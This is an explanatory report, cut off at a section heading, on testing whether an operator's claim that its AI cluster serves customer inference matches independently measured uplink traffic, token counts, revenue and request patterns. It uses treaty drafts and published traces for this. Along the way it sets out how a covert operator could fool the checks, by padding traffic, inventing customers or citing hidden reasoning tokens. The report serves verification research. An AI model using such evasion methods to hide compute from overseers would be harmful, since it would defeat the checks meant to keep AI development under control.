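# Checking a claimed AI inference service against its user traffic

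## What does the test compare, and why would an inspector need it?

A consistency test checks what an operator claims about its data centre against measurements that the operator does not control. The operator is the company or state that runs the machines, and the inspector is whoever has to decide whether to believe its claims, such as another government or an international agency. (The research literature calls them the prover and the verifier.) Researchers who write about future treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed many ways to check such claims. The consistency test particularly suits the claim that the chips in a building are answering requests from customers. An inspector may worry that the chips are instead building a new and more powerful model. Serving customers produces evidence outside the building that the inspector can compare with the claim. Requests cross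 a cable, more of them at some hours than at others, and somebody pays for the answers.

### Clusters, training and inference

The chips are accelerators, processors for the large matrix multiplications that modern AI relies on. Analysts use Nvidia's H100 as the standard unit and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". Operators connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster so that the chips can work on one job.

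Training computes a model's weights, the hundreds of billions of numbers (or more) that determine how the model behaves. Each chip processes a share of the training text and works out how the weights should change, and then the chips pool their results before the next step. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for verifying rules on training, describes runs in which hundreds or thousands of chips compute thousands or millions of these updates over weeks or months. Because the chips pool their results at every step, the links between them have to be very fast.

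Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The model reads each request as a string of tokens, units of text that are about four characters long in English, and writes its answer one token at a time. The model's weights don't change during this process. Different groups of chips can serve different customers, and the groups hardly need to exchange data.

Engineers separate a data centre's traffic into internal ("east-west") traffic, which passes between machines inside it, and uplink ("north-south") traffic, which passes between the data centre and the outside world. A training run fills the internal network but can leave the uplink nearly idle, since the training text needs to arrive only once and the product is a single set of weights. A customer service has to receive every request and send every answer over the uplink. Inference also needs some internal traffic when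 a model is too big for one accelerator, and an operator may use the uplink during a training run to copy half-finished weights to storage elsewhere, so the two workloads differ in their ratio of internal to uplink traffic.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, place their monitoring equipment at the cluster's uplink because everything the cluster legitimately exchanges with the outside world has to pass through it. They note that equipment there can prevent the results of a hidden job from being removed, but cannot directly prevent the job itself. This limit matters less for a consistency test, because the inspector is looking for customer traffic that should be on the uplink but is missing, not for signs of training.

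### What the agreement would allow

The question becomes pressing only under an agreement that bars or caps large training runs but allows inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of one, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Running existing models would stay legal, and the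 commentary on the draft gives the existing versions of ChatGPT as an example. Operators would have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility.

Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 partly because so few chips would need about two years to reach the banned level. That is a little under 12,000 chip-days, so at the same rate a cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach it in a little over a day. Real clusters of that size lose some efficiency, and a first attempt may well fail, but it would still take only days. Any cluster big enough to run a popular service could therefore break the agreement quickly.

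An inspector can't tell the two jobs apart by the hardware, because the same chips do both. Shavit goes further, arguing that even a benign and a criminal training run use the same machines and differ at most in code and data. He compares this with the problem nuclear inspectors faced with centrifuges, which could make fuel for reactors or, run for longer and in a different configuration, material for bombs. The AI case is somewhat harder than this comparison suggests, because an inspector can sample enriched uranium, whereas the product of a training run is a file. Cankaya and colleagues likewise describe computing power as much more dual-use than fissile material.

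An operator under such an agreement also has a strong reason to declare a use for its chips. Where the available checks cannot give enough assurance, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. If the operator declared approved training, inspectors would enter the building to look at code and data. Serving customers is the most natural remaining claim because it is lawful, many companies really do it, and it explains why thousands of expensive chips run day and night.

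In principle, an inspector could look inside the chips, and several proposals amount to that. Operators will resist, though, because the weights, the code and the customers' data are what they most want to keep from a rival government. Arms control offers a precedent for inspecting from outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh the larger vehicles leaving former missile plants, and in some cases X-ray them, without entering the plants. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring a data centre from its perimeter could yield "some clues" from its power draw, heat and network traffic, but that reasonable assurance would require some combination of stronger measures, such as cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors inside the building.

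### How the comparison works

Suppose an operator declares that all 10,000 accelerators in a cluster run a chat assistant for the public. If that is true, the uplink should carry about as much data as 10,000 busy chips would produce, an amount that depends on the model and the chips. Requests should rise and fall with users' waking hours. Answers should start quickly, because users are waiting for them. The service should also have customers, with accounts and payments, whom an outsider could in principle find.

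The inspector then measures each of these using a source that the operator does not run. A network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data on a cable without interrupting it, could measure volume and timing. The inspector could measure response speed by sending test requests as an ordinary customer. Payment records or interviews might show whether the customers exist. Each of these measurements is an independent observable, meaning that the operator cannot set it at will, or can set it only by spending money or effort.

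Suppose the uplink carries enough traffic to account for 2,000 of the 10,000 chips. The operator then owes the inspector an explanation for the other 8,000. There may be a good one. The company might keep spare chips for peak hours, its own staff might use the model from inside the building, or the model might be larger and slower than the inspector assumed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, lists what an inspector might do about ambiguous findings, starting with the mildest step: ask for clarification, investigate the specific point, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, demand a temporary pause of the cluster, or impose partial penalties. For a mismatch in traffic, the inspector would normally start by asking for clarification.

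The inspector learns less from a match than from a mismatch, for two reasons. First, a true declaration implies matching traffic, but other arrangements could produce the same measurements. Second, Shavit assumes the operator is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator knows roughly what the inspector will measure and prepares for it, so cheats who prepare well pass along with honest operators.

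A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 honest operators pass the test, and 60 of every 100 cheating ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that an operator is honest by 95/60, or about 1.6, while a failure multiplies the odds that it is cheating by 40/5, or 8. If the cheats get better at imitation and 90 in 100 pass, a pass is almost no evidence of honesty (95/90), but a failure still doubles the odds of cheating. All this depends on honest operators seldom failing. If a third of genuine services failed because their traffic was odd for innocent reasons, a failure would be hardly more informative than a pass. The test's usefulness therefore depends on how well the inspector knows what real services look like.

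When evidence is weak, the independence of the measurements matters more than their number. An operator might report counts of requests, active users and billed tokens that agree perfectly because they come from the same database, where one person with access could alter all three. Suppose each check catches a cheat 40 per cent of the time. Three checks that fail independently would all miss the cheat with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. If the checks always fail together, the probability is 60 per cent, whether there are three or thirty.

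Separate measurements also make cheating harder, because faking one makes another harder to fake. A cheat can easily make up missing volume by sending filler data, but the addresses that receive it have to look like customers and be active when customers would be. If the inspector can reach these supposed customers, some of them have to respond.

How independent a measurement is depends on who the operator is. A telephone company's byte counter is a decent check on a private firm that rents the line, but a poor one on a government that can instruct the telephone company. Baker and colleagues allow for an operator that is itself a state, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that those trying to evade the checks will be well-resourced states. Against such an operator, bank records and the testimony of domestic customers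 also lose much of their value, so the inspector has to rely on its own equipment or on customers abroad.

### Where the idea fits among the proposals

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work into four subgoals. The first two are to verify that the declared uses of the chips are accurate (1.A) and that those uses obey the rules (1.B). The other two are to verify that declared clusters have no large undeclared uses (2.A) and that no large undeclared clusters exist (2.B). A consistency test supports 1.A if it shows that a service is genuine, and 2.A if it shows that the service is big enough to keep the whole cluster busy. An operator with a real but modest service would satisfy the inspector on 1.A and still have most of its chips free. Baker and colleagues think a set of checks is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a sensible cheat will cheat where detection is least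 likely, so the inspector needs to check the size of the service as well as whether its customers exist.

The test doesn't help with 1.B, since traffic volume doesn't show whether a permitted model is doing something dangerous for its users. It also doesn't help with 2.B, because nobody can compare a declaration with traffic at an undeclared site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a situation in which the large clusters are very likely known and monitored, while covert violators may have small secret ones.

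For 2.A the usual approach is compute accounting, as described by Scher and Thiergart. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspector confirms enough of the entries to argue that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise states that, to show no significant unverified work took place in a data centre, the operator must verifiably account for all or nearly all of the work that did. Measuring traffic could be an easy way to bound how many of those chip-hours went to customers.

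Scher and Thiergart also review ways to classify workloads as training or inference without full access. They consider power consumption and other coarse readings from the chips, secure processors beside each chip, temporary access to the code, and limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips, which would leave room for tokens but not for the updates that training requires. Recomputation, in which the inspector reruns a sample of the logged work to see whether the results match, is another such method. They expect classification from non-invasive measures to be difficult against a determined state.

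Baker and colleagues are more sceptical still. They regard 15 mechanisms as merely supplementary, either because their scope is too narrow to complete any subgoal or because an operator could clearly get round them. The list includes workload classification, financial audits and what they call sanity checks, their example being an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. They also object to relying on tests of public products, because such tests miss any use that is not public and a dishonest operator may recognise the tester. A consistency test on customer traffic is closest to these supplementary mechanisms, and the ranking seems fair for any single measurement of this kind.

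There are still two reasons to take the idea seriously. The first is that most of the stronger mechanisms are not ready. Scher and Thiergart say that the great majority of the approaches they survey need years of research first, and Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to evade the technical ones until there is substantial progress. The second is that evasion can itself leave evidence. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre under water and must hire one of the few firms that know how to build one, whose staff may talk. An operator that invents customers for thousands of accelerators would also need accomplices, though probably fewer.

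The literature covers taps, bandwidth and power much more than customers and demand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorises the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, five include limits on bandwidth or latency, and four include monitoring devices outside the chips. No category covers whether a declared service has real users, or whether demand for it would fill the cluster. The nearest is a requirement, found in two proposals, that companies renting out chips know their customers, which is meant to screen who gets access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the access or hardware rules they require, and also focuses on finding unauthorised training and data centres. Evidence of what genuine demand looks like has to come from the records of commercial services, and from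 inspectors in other fields who have had to tell real customers from invented ones.

No treaty in force uses any of this. The draft by Scher and colleagues is a research group's proposal, and they acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

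## How much traffic should a cluster of a given size produce?

An inspector who concludes that traffic accounts for only 2,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips must already know how much traffic one busy chip produces. That figure belongs to a chain of simple arithmetic, which starts with hardware an inspector can count and ends with customers and money:

- output tokens per day = chips × utilisation × output tokens per chip-second × 86,400
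- requests per day = output tokens per day ÷ output tokens per request
- users = requests per day ÷ requests per user per day
- revenue per day = tokens per day × price per token

Utilisation is the share of the day that the chips spend serving customers. A chip-second is one chip working for one second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Each line of the calculation adds another average, and errors in the averages multiply, so an estimate of users is much less certain than an estimate of tokens.

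To test a declaration, the inspector runs the first line backwards. Dividing the tokens that left the building by what one chip should write in the same time gives the number of chips that the traffic accounts for. The remainder is the unexplained compute. As a share of the cluster:

unexplained compute = 1 − observed output tokens ÷ (chips × output tokens per chip-second × seconds)

This formula does not include utilisation. An idle chip and a chip on a secret training run look the same in the uplink traffic, so both count as unexplained until the operator accounts for them.

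### DeepSeek's published day

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually complete numbers for a real service. Its post *Day 6* covers every request to its V3 and R1 models from its website, app and programming interface (API) in the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, Beijing time. The service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, occupying an average of 226.75 nodes. Each node is a server with eight H800s, a Chinese-market version of the H100 with slower links between chips, so the service used an average of 1,814 chips, or about 157 million chip-seconds over the day. It therefore generated about 1,070 output tokens per chip-second.

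The same chip-seconds also had to cover processing the input. Inference consists of prefill, in which the chips process the whole prompt, and decode, in which they generate the answer token by token. DeepSeek reports about 73,700 input tokens per second for a node doing prefill and 14,800 output tokens per second for a node doing decode. At those rates, the day's input would keep 95.5 nodes busy around the clock and the output 131.4, for a total of 226.9, close to the 226.75 that DeepSeek reports. This agreement supports the arithmetic but is not evidence that the figures are true, since they all come from DeepSeek's own logs.

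An outside benchmark provides a partial check. The group behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, ran DeepSeek's model on 96 rented H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens per second for a prefill node and 22,300 output tokens per second for a decode node, with prompts of 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek answered 342 billion of its 608 billion input tokens from a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the chips most of the computation. Assuming cached tokens need no computation, DeepSeek would have needed about 146 nodes for the day's traffic at the benchmark rates. It used 1.55 times as many.

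Some of that gap is easy to explain. Each token DeepSeek's chips generated had an average of almost 5,000 tokens of context before it, which slows generation, and a live service needs spare capacity because requests arrive unpredictably. But an inspector who relied on the benchmark would have been unable to account for 36 per cent of the chips on a day when, by DeepSeek's account, all of them were serving customers.

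### A claimed cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 H800s, all serving a model like DeepSeek's. At 1,070 output tokens per chip-second, they should produce about 0.93 trillion tokens a day. The inspector counts 0.4 trillion, which accounts for about 4,300 chips and leaves 5,700 unexplained. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, those 5,700 chips would take a little over two days to reach the size of training run that their draft treaty bans.

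Some of the gap may be spare capacity for peak hours. DeepSeek's service peaked at 278 nodes and averaged 226.75. If the declared cluster has the same pattern, the expected output falls to about 0.76 trillion and the unexplained share to 47 per cent. Chips under repair, internal use by staff, a larger model or worse software could explain more of the gap.

The explanation that most weakens the test is simply that customers may send longer prompts. The best public record of request sizes comes from Chutes, a platform that serves open models to the public. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens over a year, so customers sent about 14 tokens for each one they got back. On DeepSeek's day the ratio was 3.6. If DeepSeek's chips had to serve the Chutes mix, more of them would be processing input, and the average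 would drop from 1,070 output tokens per chip-second to about 480. The 10,000 chips would then produce only 0.42 trillion tokens a day, and the observed 0.4 trillion would leave less than 4 per cent unexplained.

So the same count of output tokens can look like a cluster with more than half its chips missing or like one that is nearly full. The inspector can avoid this trap by counting input as well, and using a separate rate for each:

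chips accounted for = (input tokens ÷ 9,200 + output tokens ÷ 1,850) ÷ 86,400

The two rates are DeepSeek's per-node figures divided by eight, and they hold only if the share of input read from cache is about the same as on the day DeepSeek reported.

### Turning tokens into bytes

A network tap that can't read the traffic measures bytes, so comparing its readings with a cluster's expected output requires converting tokens to bytes. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates the byte rate for a standard unit of 256 H100s or H200s in 32 servers. Using DeepSeek's node rates, with 6 servers assigned to prefill and 26 to decode, Cankaya gets 385,000 output tokens per second. Many services stream their answers in a format that OpenAI introduced, which sends each token in its own package with an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name. Cankaya's example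 package uses 228 characters to deliver one word, "Hello". Rounding up to 250 bytes per token gives 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s), for the unit, and about 600 Gb/s for a data centre with 200,000 chips.

Cankaya probably assigns too large a share of the chips to decode. His split follows DeepSeek's deployment units, which use 4 nodes for prefill and 18 for decode, but DeepSeek's daily totals imply that about 42 per cent of the nodes were doing prefill. With that share, the 256 chips would write about 274,000 tokens per second and send 0.55 Gb/s. The difference hardly affects his argument that cheap equipment can keep up with the traffic. But if an inspector used his split to look for missing traffic, an honest operator's traffic would appear to be 29 per cent below the expected level.

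The larger problem is the figure of 250 bytes per token. English text takes about four bytes per token, and compression can roughly halve that. At DeepSeek's rate, the 10,000 chips would send about 21 Gb/s streaming every answer in Cankaya's format, 0.34 Gb/s as bare text and 0.17 Gb/s as compressed text, with the same customers and computing in each case. An inspector who assumed four bytes per token would mistake a service that streams in Cankaya's format and keeps 160 chips busy for one that keeps all 10,000 busy.

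An honest service's bytes per token can also vary within this range. Programs that call a model often don't need the answer streamed and request it all at once, in a single package. For the average Chutes answer of about 410 tokens, that cuts the traffic from roughly 100 kilobytes to under 2. Nixon and colleagues found that such calls made up a growing share of the traffic over the year, so bytes per token on the platform would have fallen for reasons unrelated to how busy the chips were.

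Images and video widen the range further. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists 0.98 images per second for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on one H100. If each image is a one-megabyte file, the chip sends about a megabyte per second, nearly four times what it would send as streamed text and over 200 times what it would send as bare text. Video produces much less traffic per chip than images. A rack of 72 GB300s, a more recent chip, makes 0.655 clips per second with the video generator Wan2.2, so each clip takes about 110 chip-seconds. At an assumed five megabytes per clip, each chip sends only about 45 kilobytes per second, so a busy video service can look nearly idle next to an image service of the same size. Where customers upload pictures for a model to describe, most of the traffic is inbound, and the answers may be a few words long.

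Tokens are the better unit because each one takes a fairly stable amount of computation for a given model and setting, however the operator packages it. The inspector needs more access to count tokens, either by reading the traffic or by counting the packages in a stream. Package counts become unreliable once the operator puts several tokens in each package.

### Tokens that mislead

Even an exact count of the tokens on the uplink can misstate the work behind them, in either direction.

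Counting cached input at the full rate makes a cluster look busier than it is. When a customer continues a conversation, the program usually sends the whole history again, and the service reuses the results it stored the first time. On the day DeepSeek reported, 56 per cent of the input came from cache. Coding agents, which work through long software tasks step by step, reuse far more. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the firm's benchmark built from real sessions with such agents. The median request has 140,000 input tokens, and the service could in theory take 99.2 per cent of a typical request from cache, leaving about 1,100 tokens to process. An inspector who counted all 140,000 at the full rate would overstate the work of reading the input about 125-fold, which would help a cheating operator that had a few real coding customers.

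Reasoning tokens have the opposite effect. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and some services send the customer only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528* gives DeepSeek's own figures for an updated version of R1, which used about 23,000 reasoning tokens per question on a mathematics competition for American school students, up from about 12,000 for the previous version. If a service hid that reasoning and sent a 500-token answer, about one token in 47 would reach the uplink. This is close to a worst case, because everyday questions need much less reasoning than competition problems. But the increase between versions shows that a routine update can nearly double the hidden work per question without changing what the customer receives.

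Hidden reasoning is also the easiest excuse for a cheating operator to give for low traffic, because an inspector can't disprove it by measuring the uplink. To check the claim, the inspector would need the operator's logs and some way to confirm them, such as recomputing a sample.

### From tokens to customers and money

According to the Chutes records, the platform handled 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users over the year to April 2026. The average request had about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens, and the average user made about 53 requests a day. At those averages, 0.4 trillion output tokens a day would correspond to about 970 million requests from 18 million users.

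The 18 million figure deserves little weight. Nixon and colleagues found that most users send few requests while a small number send very large numbers of them, so hardly any users are near the mean of 53 a day. They suspect that many of the heavy users are automated applications or intermediaries that pass on other people's requests. The same tokens could come from a few hundred business accounts, each serving customers the operator never sees.

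The average request size is also suspect. Dividing DeepSeek's 168 billion output tokens by the Chutes average for output tokens per request gives about 410 million requests for the day, but dividing its 608 billion input tokens by the Chutes average for input tokens gives about 104 million. DeepSeek's customers evidently sent a different kind of request. An inspector can make the same comparison for any service, and a wide gap between the two results means that the borrowed averages don't fit.

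DeepSeek calculated revenue by multiplying its tokens by R1's list prices, which were $0.14 per million for cached input, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. This gives $562,027 for the day, or about $310 per chip. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 per hour each would cost $87,072. At the same revenue per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would take in about $3.1 million a day. Cankaya's figure for his 256-chip unit is $100,000 a day, or $390 per chip. He assumes 50 billion output tokens a day at $2 per million, but his own rate of 385,000 tokens per second gives only 33 billion, which would lower revenue to $260 per chip.

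All of these are closer to ceilings than to estimates. DeepSeek states that its real revenue was substantially lower, because V3 cost less than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. A service with millions of users can lawfully earn nothing. Revenue far below the ceiling is therefore weak evidence against the operator, though revenue far above it would be odd. How much invoices add depends on whether an outsider can trace them to real customers.

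### Which uncertainty is largest

The rate of 1,070 tokens per chip-second is now badly out of date for new hardware. MLPerf, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, includes DeepSeek's R1 model. In the September 2026 results that NVIDIA lists, a GB300 generates about 7,000 tokens per second with a modest limit on response time. Its successor, the Vera Rubin chip, generates about 16,300 in a preview submission. At the GB300's benchmark rate, 10,000 chips would produce 6.1 trillion tokens a day. An inspector still using DeepSeek's 2025 rate would expect only 0.93 trillion, about 15 per cent of that, which would make it easier for a cheating operator to pass the check while using chips for other work.

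Software can change the rate even when the chips stay the same. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, followed a new DeepSeek model for six weeks after its release. On the B200 chip, output per megawatt rose about 1.7-fold through software alone. On AMD's MI355X, it rose more than 100-fold in under a month, because the first version barely ran. Established models gain less, but still noticeably. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports software gains of up to 1.6 times between the last two rounds, and up to 2.7 times in the round before.

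How fast a service chooses to answer affects its token output more than its software or model does. A chip works most efficiently when it serves many customers in one batch, but a larger batch makes each of them wait longer for the next token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* reports a steeper drop on the coding-agent benchmark. One chip handled 65,387 tokens per second, including cached input, when each user received 100 tokens per second, but 3,017 when each received 200. Some companies now charge extra for fast answers. A company that sold mainly those could be using its whole cluster for inference, as it claims, while producing a twentieth of the tokens that the inspector expected.

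| Factor | Evidence | Effect on the estimate | How an inspector could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for each user | 5,900 down to 200 tokens/s per chip (SemiAnalysis) | about 30× | time the answers to test requests |
| Chip generation | R1 with no response limit: 1,253 tokens/s on an H200 in 2025 (NVIDIA), 16,400 on Vera Rubin in 2026 (NVIDIA) | about 13×, software included | identify the chips |
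| Model | on a B300: 8,600 tokens/s for R1, 21,400 for the small Llama 3.1 8B (NVIDIA) | about 2.5× | check which model answers |
| Length of prompts | 1,070 or 480 output tokens per chip-second, from DeepSeek's and Chutes' mixes | about 2.2× | count input as well as output |
| Software | 1.7× in six weeks (Shan and colleagues) | about 2×, far more for a new model on unfamiliar chips | use rates from the same month |
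| Benchmark against live service | 146 nodes against 227 for DeepSeek's day | about 1.6× | use records of real services |
| Hidden reasoning | 23,000 tokens computed for an assumed 500 sent | up to 47× | sample the logs and recompute |
| Bytes per token | 2 to 250 | up to 125× | count tokens instead |

Bytes per token has the widest range in the table, but that uncertainty doesn't affect an inspector who can count tokens. The largest remaining uncertainty, for any service that sends its customers everything it computes, is speed per user. This is one of the easier factors to measure from outside, although the operator could claim that its other customers pay for a faster tier than the one the inspector tried.

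Even if the inspector knows the chips, the model and the speed, and has counted both input and output, an expected rate taken from a benchmark can still be off because of differences in software and the slack in a live service. Together, these could make an honest operator's traffic look about 2.7 times too small, so traffic that accounts for only half of the chips is within the margin of error. Traffic that accounts for only a tenth falls outside that margin, unless the operator hides its models' reasoning. In that case, the inspector needs the logs before drawing any conclusion from the gap.

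## What does real inference traffic look like?

Even under good conditions, counting tokens leaves an inspector with a wide margin of error. The pattern of the traffic provides separate evidence, including when and how unevenly requests arrive, how long they are, how soon the same customer returns and how quickly an answer starts. Engineers study these patterns to size clusters and schedule work, and some companies let them publish traces, which are logs of real requests that record times and sizes but usually not the text.

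### Three large traces

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio, a platform with roughly 10,000 chips in dozens of regions. The arrival times and request sizes come from four months of the platform's logs. The traces cover 12 models, including a 310-billion-parameter general model, a code-completion model and DeepSeek's R1, but only a week or a month of traffic for each.

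The Chutes trace runs much longer, from April 2025 to April 2026, and covers 9,174 models, including 5,252 that users deployed privately. Nixon and colleagues have each request's start and finish times, model, anonymous user number, token counts and delay before the answer began.

*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes 1.48 billion requests over four months on a commercial marketplace with about 10,000 chips on more than 4,000 machines around the world. The records include arrival time, model and length, but nothing that identifies users.

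All three platforms sell access to models. Some of their customers use those models to run chatbots, but none of the traces was recorded within a mass-market chatbot service. The companies supplied the logs themselves, though they had no obvious reason to distort them.

### Does real traffic sleep at night?

Xiang and colleagues found that request rates on Alibaba's platform peak in the afternoon and drop sharply in the early morning, most steeply for the code-completion model. Traffic on Chutes was highest in the afternoon and evening (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. This daily and weekly pattern lasted all year, while total volume rose to a peak in late summer and autumn and then fell.

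Zhang and colleagues see no marked daily cycle in the number of requests on their marketplace, which they attribute to its worldwide customers. Platform size is unlikely to explain this, since the marketplace averaged about 140 requests a second and Chutes about 190.

Demand from different time zones can cancel out a service's daily cycle. Suppose demand in one region follows 1 + a × cos(2πt/24), where t is the hour and a is the size of the daily swing. Three such regions eight hours apart have a total demand of 3 at every hour, because the cosines cancel. Real markets aren't so evenly spaced, so most global services probably have a weaker cycle rather than none.

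Request volume on the marketplace hardly changed over the day, but the jumps in request count from one second to the next were smallest around midday and largest late at night, for every group of models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that busy periods are smoother than quiet ones, which is hard to reconcile with such steady volume. Perhaps volume has a small daily cycle.

Traffic to individual models is harder to predict. Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Prism*, examined four traces lasting between 11 days and 16 months: two from companies that sell access to models, Hyperbolic and Novita AI, and two from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. For each model, they correlated the request rate over one day with the rate over the next. A model with a strong and regular daily cycle would score close to 1, but the scores clustered near 0, so a model's traffic at a given hour barely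 helped predict its traffic at the same hour the next day.

This result conflicts with Alibaba's less than it seems to. Models in the Novita trace were idle more than 70 per cent of the time on average, whereas Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter general model received about 800 requests a second. A popular model's traffic averages out the habits of many customers, while an unpopular model's traffic depends on when individual customers run jobs.

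The honest marketplace would therefore fail a rule that real traffic must drop at night. So would many small models elsewhere, if the inspector applied the rule to each model separately. The rule works better if the expected pattern depends on the customers the operator has declared. If they are office workers in one country, the service's total traffic should peak in the day, drop before dawn and be lower at weekends. If they are spread across the world, the total could have almost any shape. The inspector would then need to sort requests by origin, look for a daily cycle in each region, and get some evidence that the customers are that widely spread. Even then, an operator can use a simple timer to add a daily cycle to invented traffic.

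### Burstiness

Burstiness is how unevenly requests arrive, and the usual measure is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between them:

CV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Five gaps of 4 seconds each have a CV of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 seconds have the same mean but a standard deviation of 6, so the CV is 1.5. When many customers act independently, the gaps follow an exponential distribution and the CV is 1. Engineers call traffic bursty when the CV is above 1.

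Xiang and colleagues found bursty arrivals for general-purpose models, but no single distribution fit them all. Over a 20-minute window, a gamma distribution best fit the gaps between requests for the largest model, a Weibull distribution best fit those for the middle-sized one, and an exponential distribution was good enough for the smallest. Burstiness also changed from day to day, with the largest model's traffic bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steady by Thursday. Traffic to a role-playing model was never bursty on the day they examined, and R1's traffic had a coefficient of variation of about 1 or slightly less. Xiang and colleagues suspect that people in conversation send requests one at a time, while programs submit them in batches.

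Most models on Chutes had bursty traffic, including the busy ones, and busy minutes tended to follow busy minutes. Zhang and colleagues also report a CV, but theirs is the CV of the number of requests in each second. For purely random arrivals averaging λ per second, that CV is 1/√λ, so it is 1 at one request per second and 0.1 at a hundred. A busier model therefore looks smoother on this measure even if its customers behave the same way.

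One of Zhang and colleagues' main findings is that small models had a low CV but large jumps between one second and the next. Large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, had a high CV and smaller jumps. Zhang and colleagues treat these as two kinds of burstiness. But their measure of the jumps, the mean squared difference between successive seconds, is about 2λ for random arrivals, so it rises with traffic while the CV falls. Part of the contrast may come from small models receiving more frequent requests.

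An inspector can't set a pass mark for burstiness because genuine services have CVs both above and below 1, and a single model's CV can cross 1 within a week. Only extreme values are informative. Evenly spaced requests, with a CV near 0, would match none of these services.

### A few clients send most of the requests

Xiang and colleagues traced much of this variation to a few customers, which they call clients. A client may be a single user or an application with its own users. For Alibaba's smallest general model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90 per cent of the requests. R1's requests were spread across more clients, but 10 of its 25,913 clients still sent about half.

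Each large client's request lengths changed little over 48 hours, and most of these clients also stayed about equally bursty, but the rate at which each one sent requests varied. The small model's traffic became bursty on a Tuesday night, just after a large client that sent its requests in bursts increased its rate. The average prompt got shorter between midnight and morning because the same client, whose prompts were short, was sending more requests.

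Heavy concentration is therefore normal for a service that sells to developers, and an inspector who expects thousands of similar users will suspect honest operators. Genuine traffic can look artificial in other ways too. One large client of an Alibaba image model sent only images of the same size, about 1,200 tokens each, for a whole day. On Chutes, many users of one popular model became active within the same few days and sent their requests at similar times. Nixon and colleagues suggest that some customers may split their traffic over several accounts to get around the platform's limits.

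If a few clients account for most of the traffic, a sudden change in the total should usually come from one or two of them, and the operator should be able to tell an inspector which ones. Client identities normally come from the operator's own logs, though, so an outside party would have to confirm them.

### Lengths

Most prompts are fairly short and a few are very long. Xiang and colleagues model input lengths for general-purpose models as a mixture of two heavy-tailed distributions, the log-normal and the Pareto, while Zhang and colleagues find the log-normal sufficient. Output lengths on Alibaba's platform mostly follow an exponential distribution, so an answer that has already reached 500 tokens has, on average, as many tokens left as one that has just begun.

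Xiang and colleagues find only a weak relation between prompt length and answer length, while Zhang and colleagues find that the relation depends on the model. For small conventional models, the median answer lengthens until the prompt reaches about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, then shrinks by more than 60 per cent. For mixture-of-experts models, the median answer grows three- or fourfold and then levels off. The mix of tasks probably affects the relation too, since people often paste in a very long document to get a short summary.

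Average lengths also change within a day. On Alibaba's platform, the largest average input length over the day was up to 1.63 times the smallest, and the largest average output length was up to 1.46 times the smallest. Input and output lengths changed separately, so a model's prompts could get longer in the afternoon while its answers got shorter. An inspector who applied averages from a one-hour sample to the whole day could be off by half.

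In the Alibaba trace, R1's reasoning was about four times as long as its answers. A service that hid the reasoning would send about one in five generated tokens over the uplink, compared with one in 47 in the competition-mathematics example. An operator who attributes a fiftyfold shortfall to hidden reasoning would have to show that its customers ask unusually hard questions.

### Returning customers and the wait for the first token

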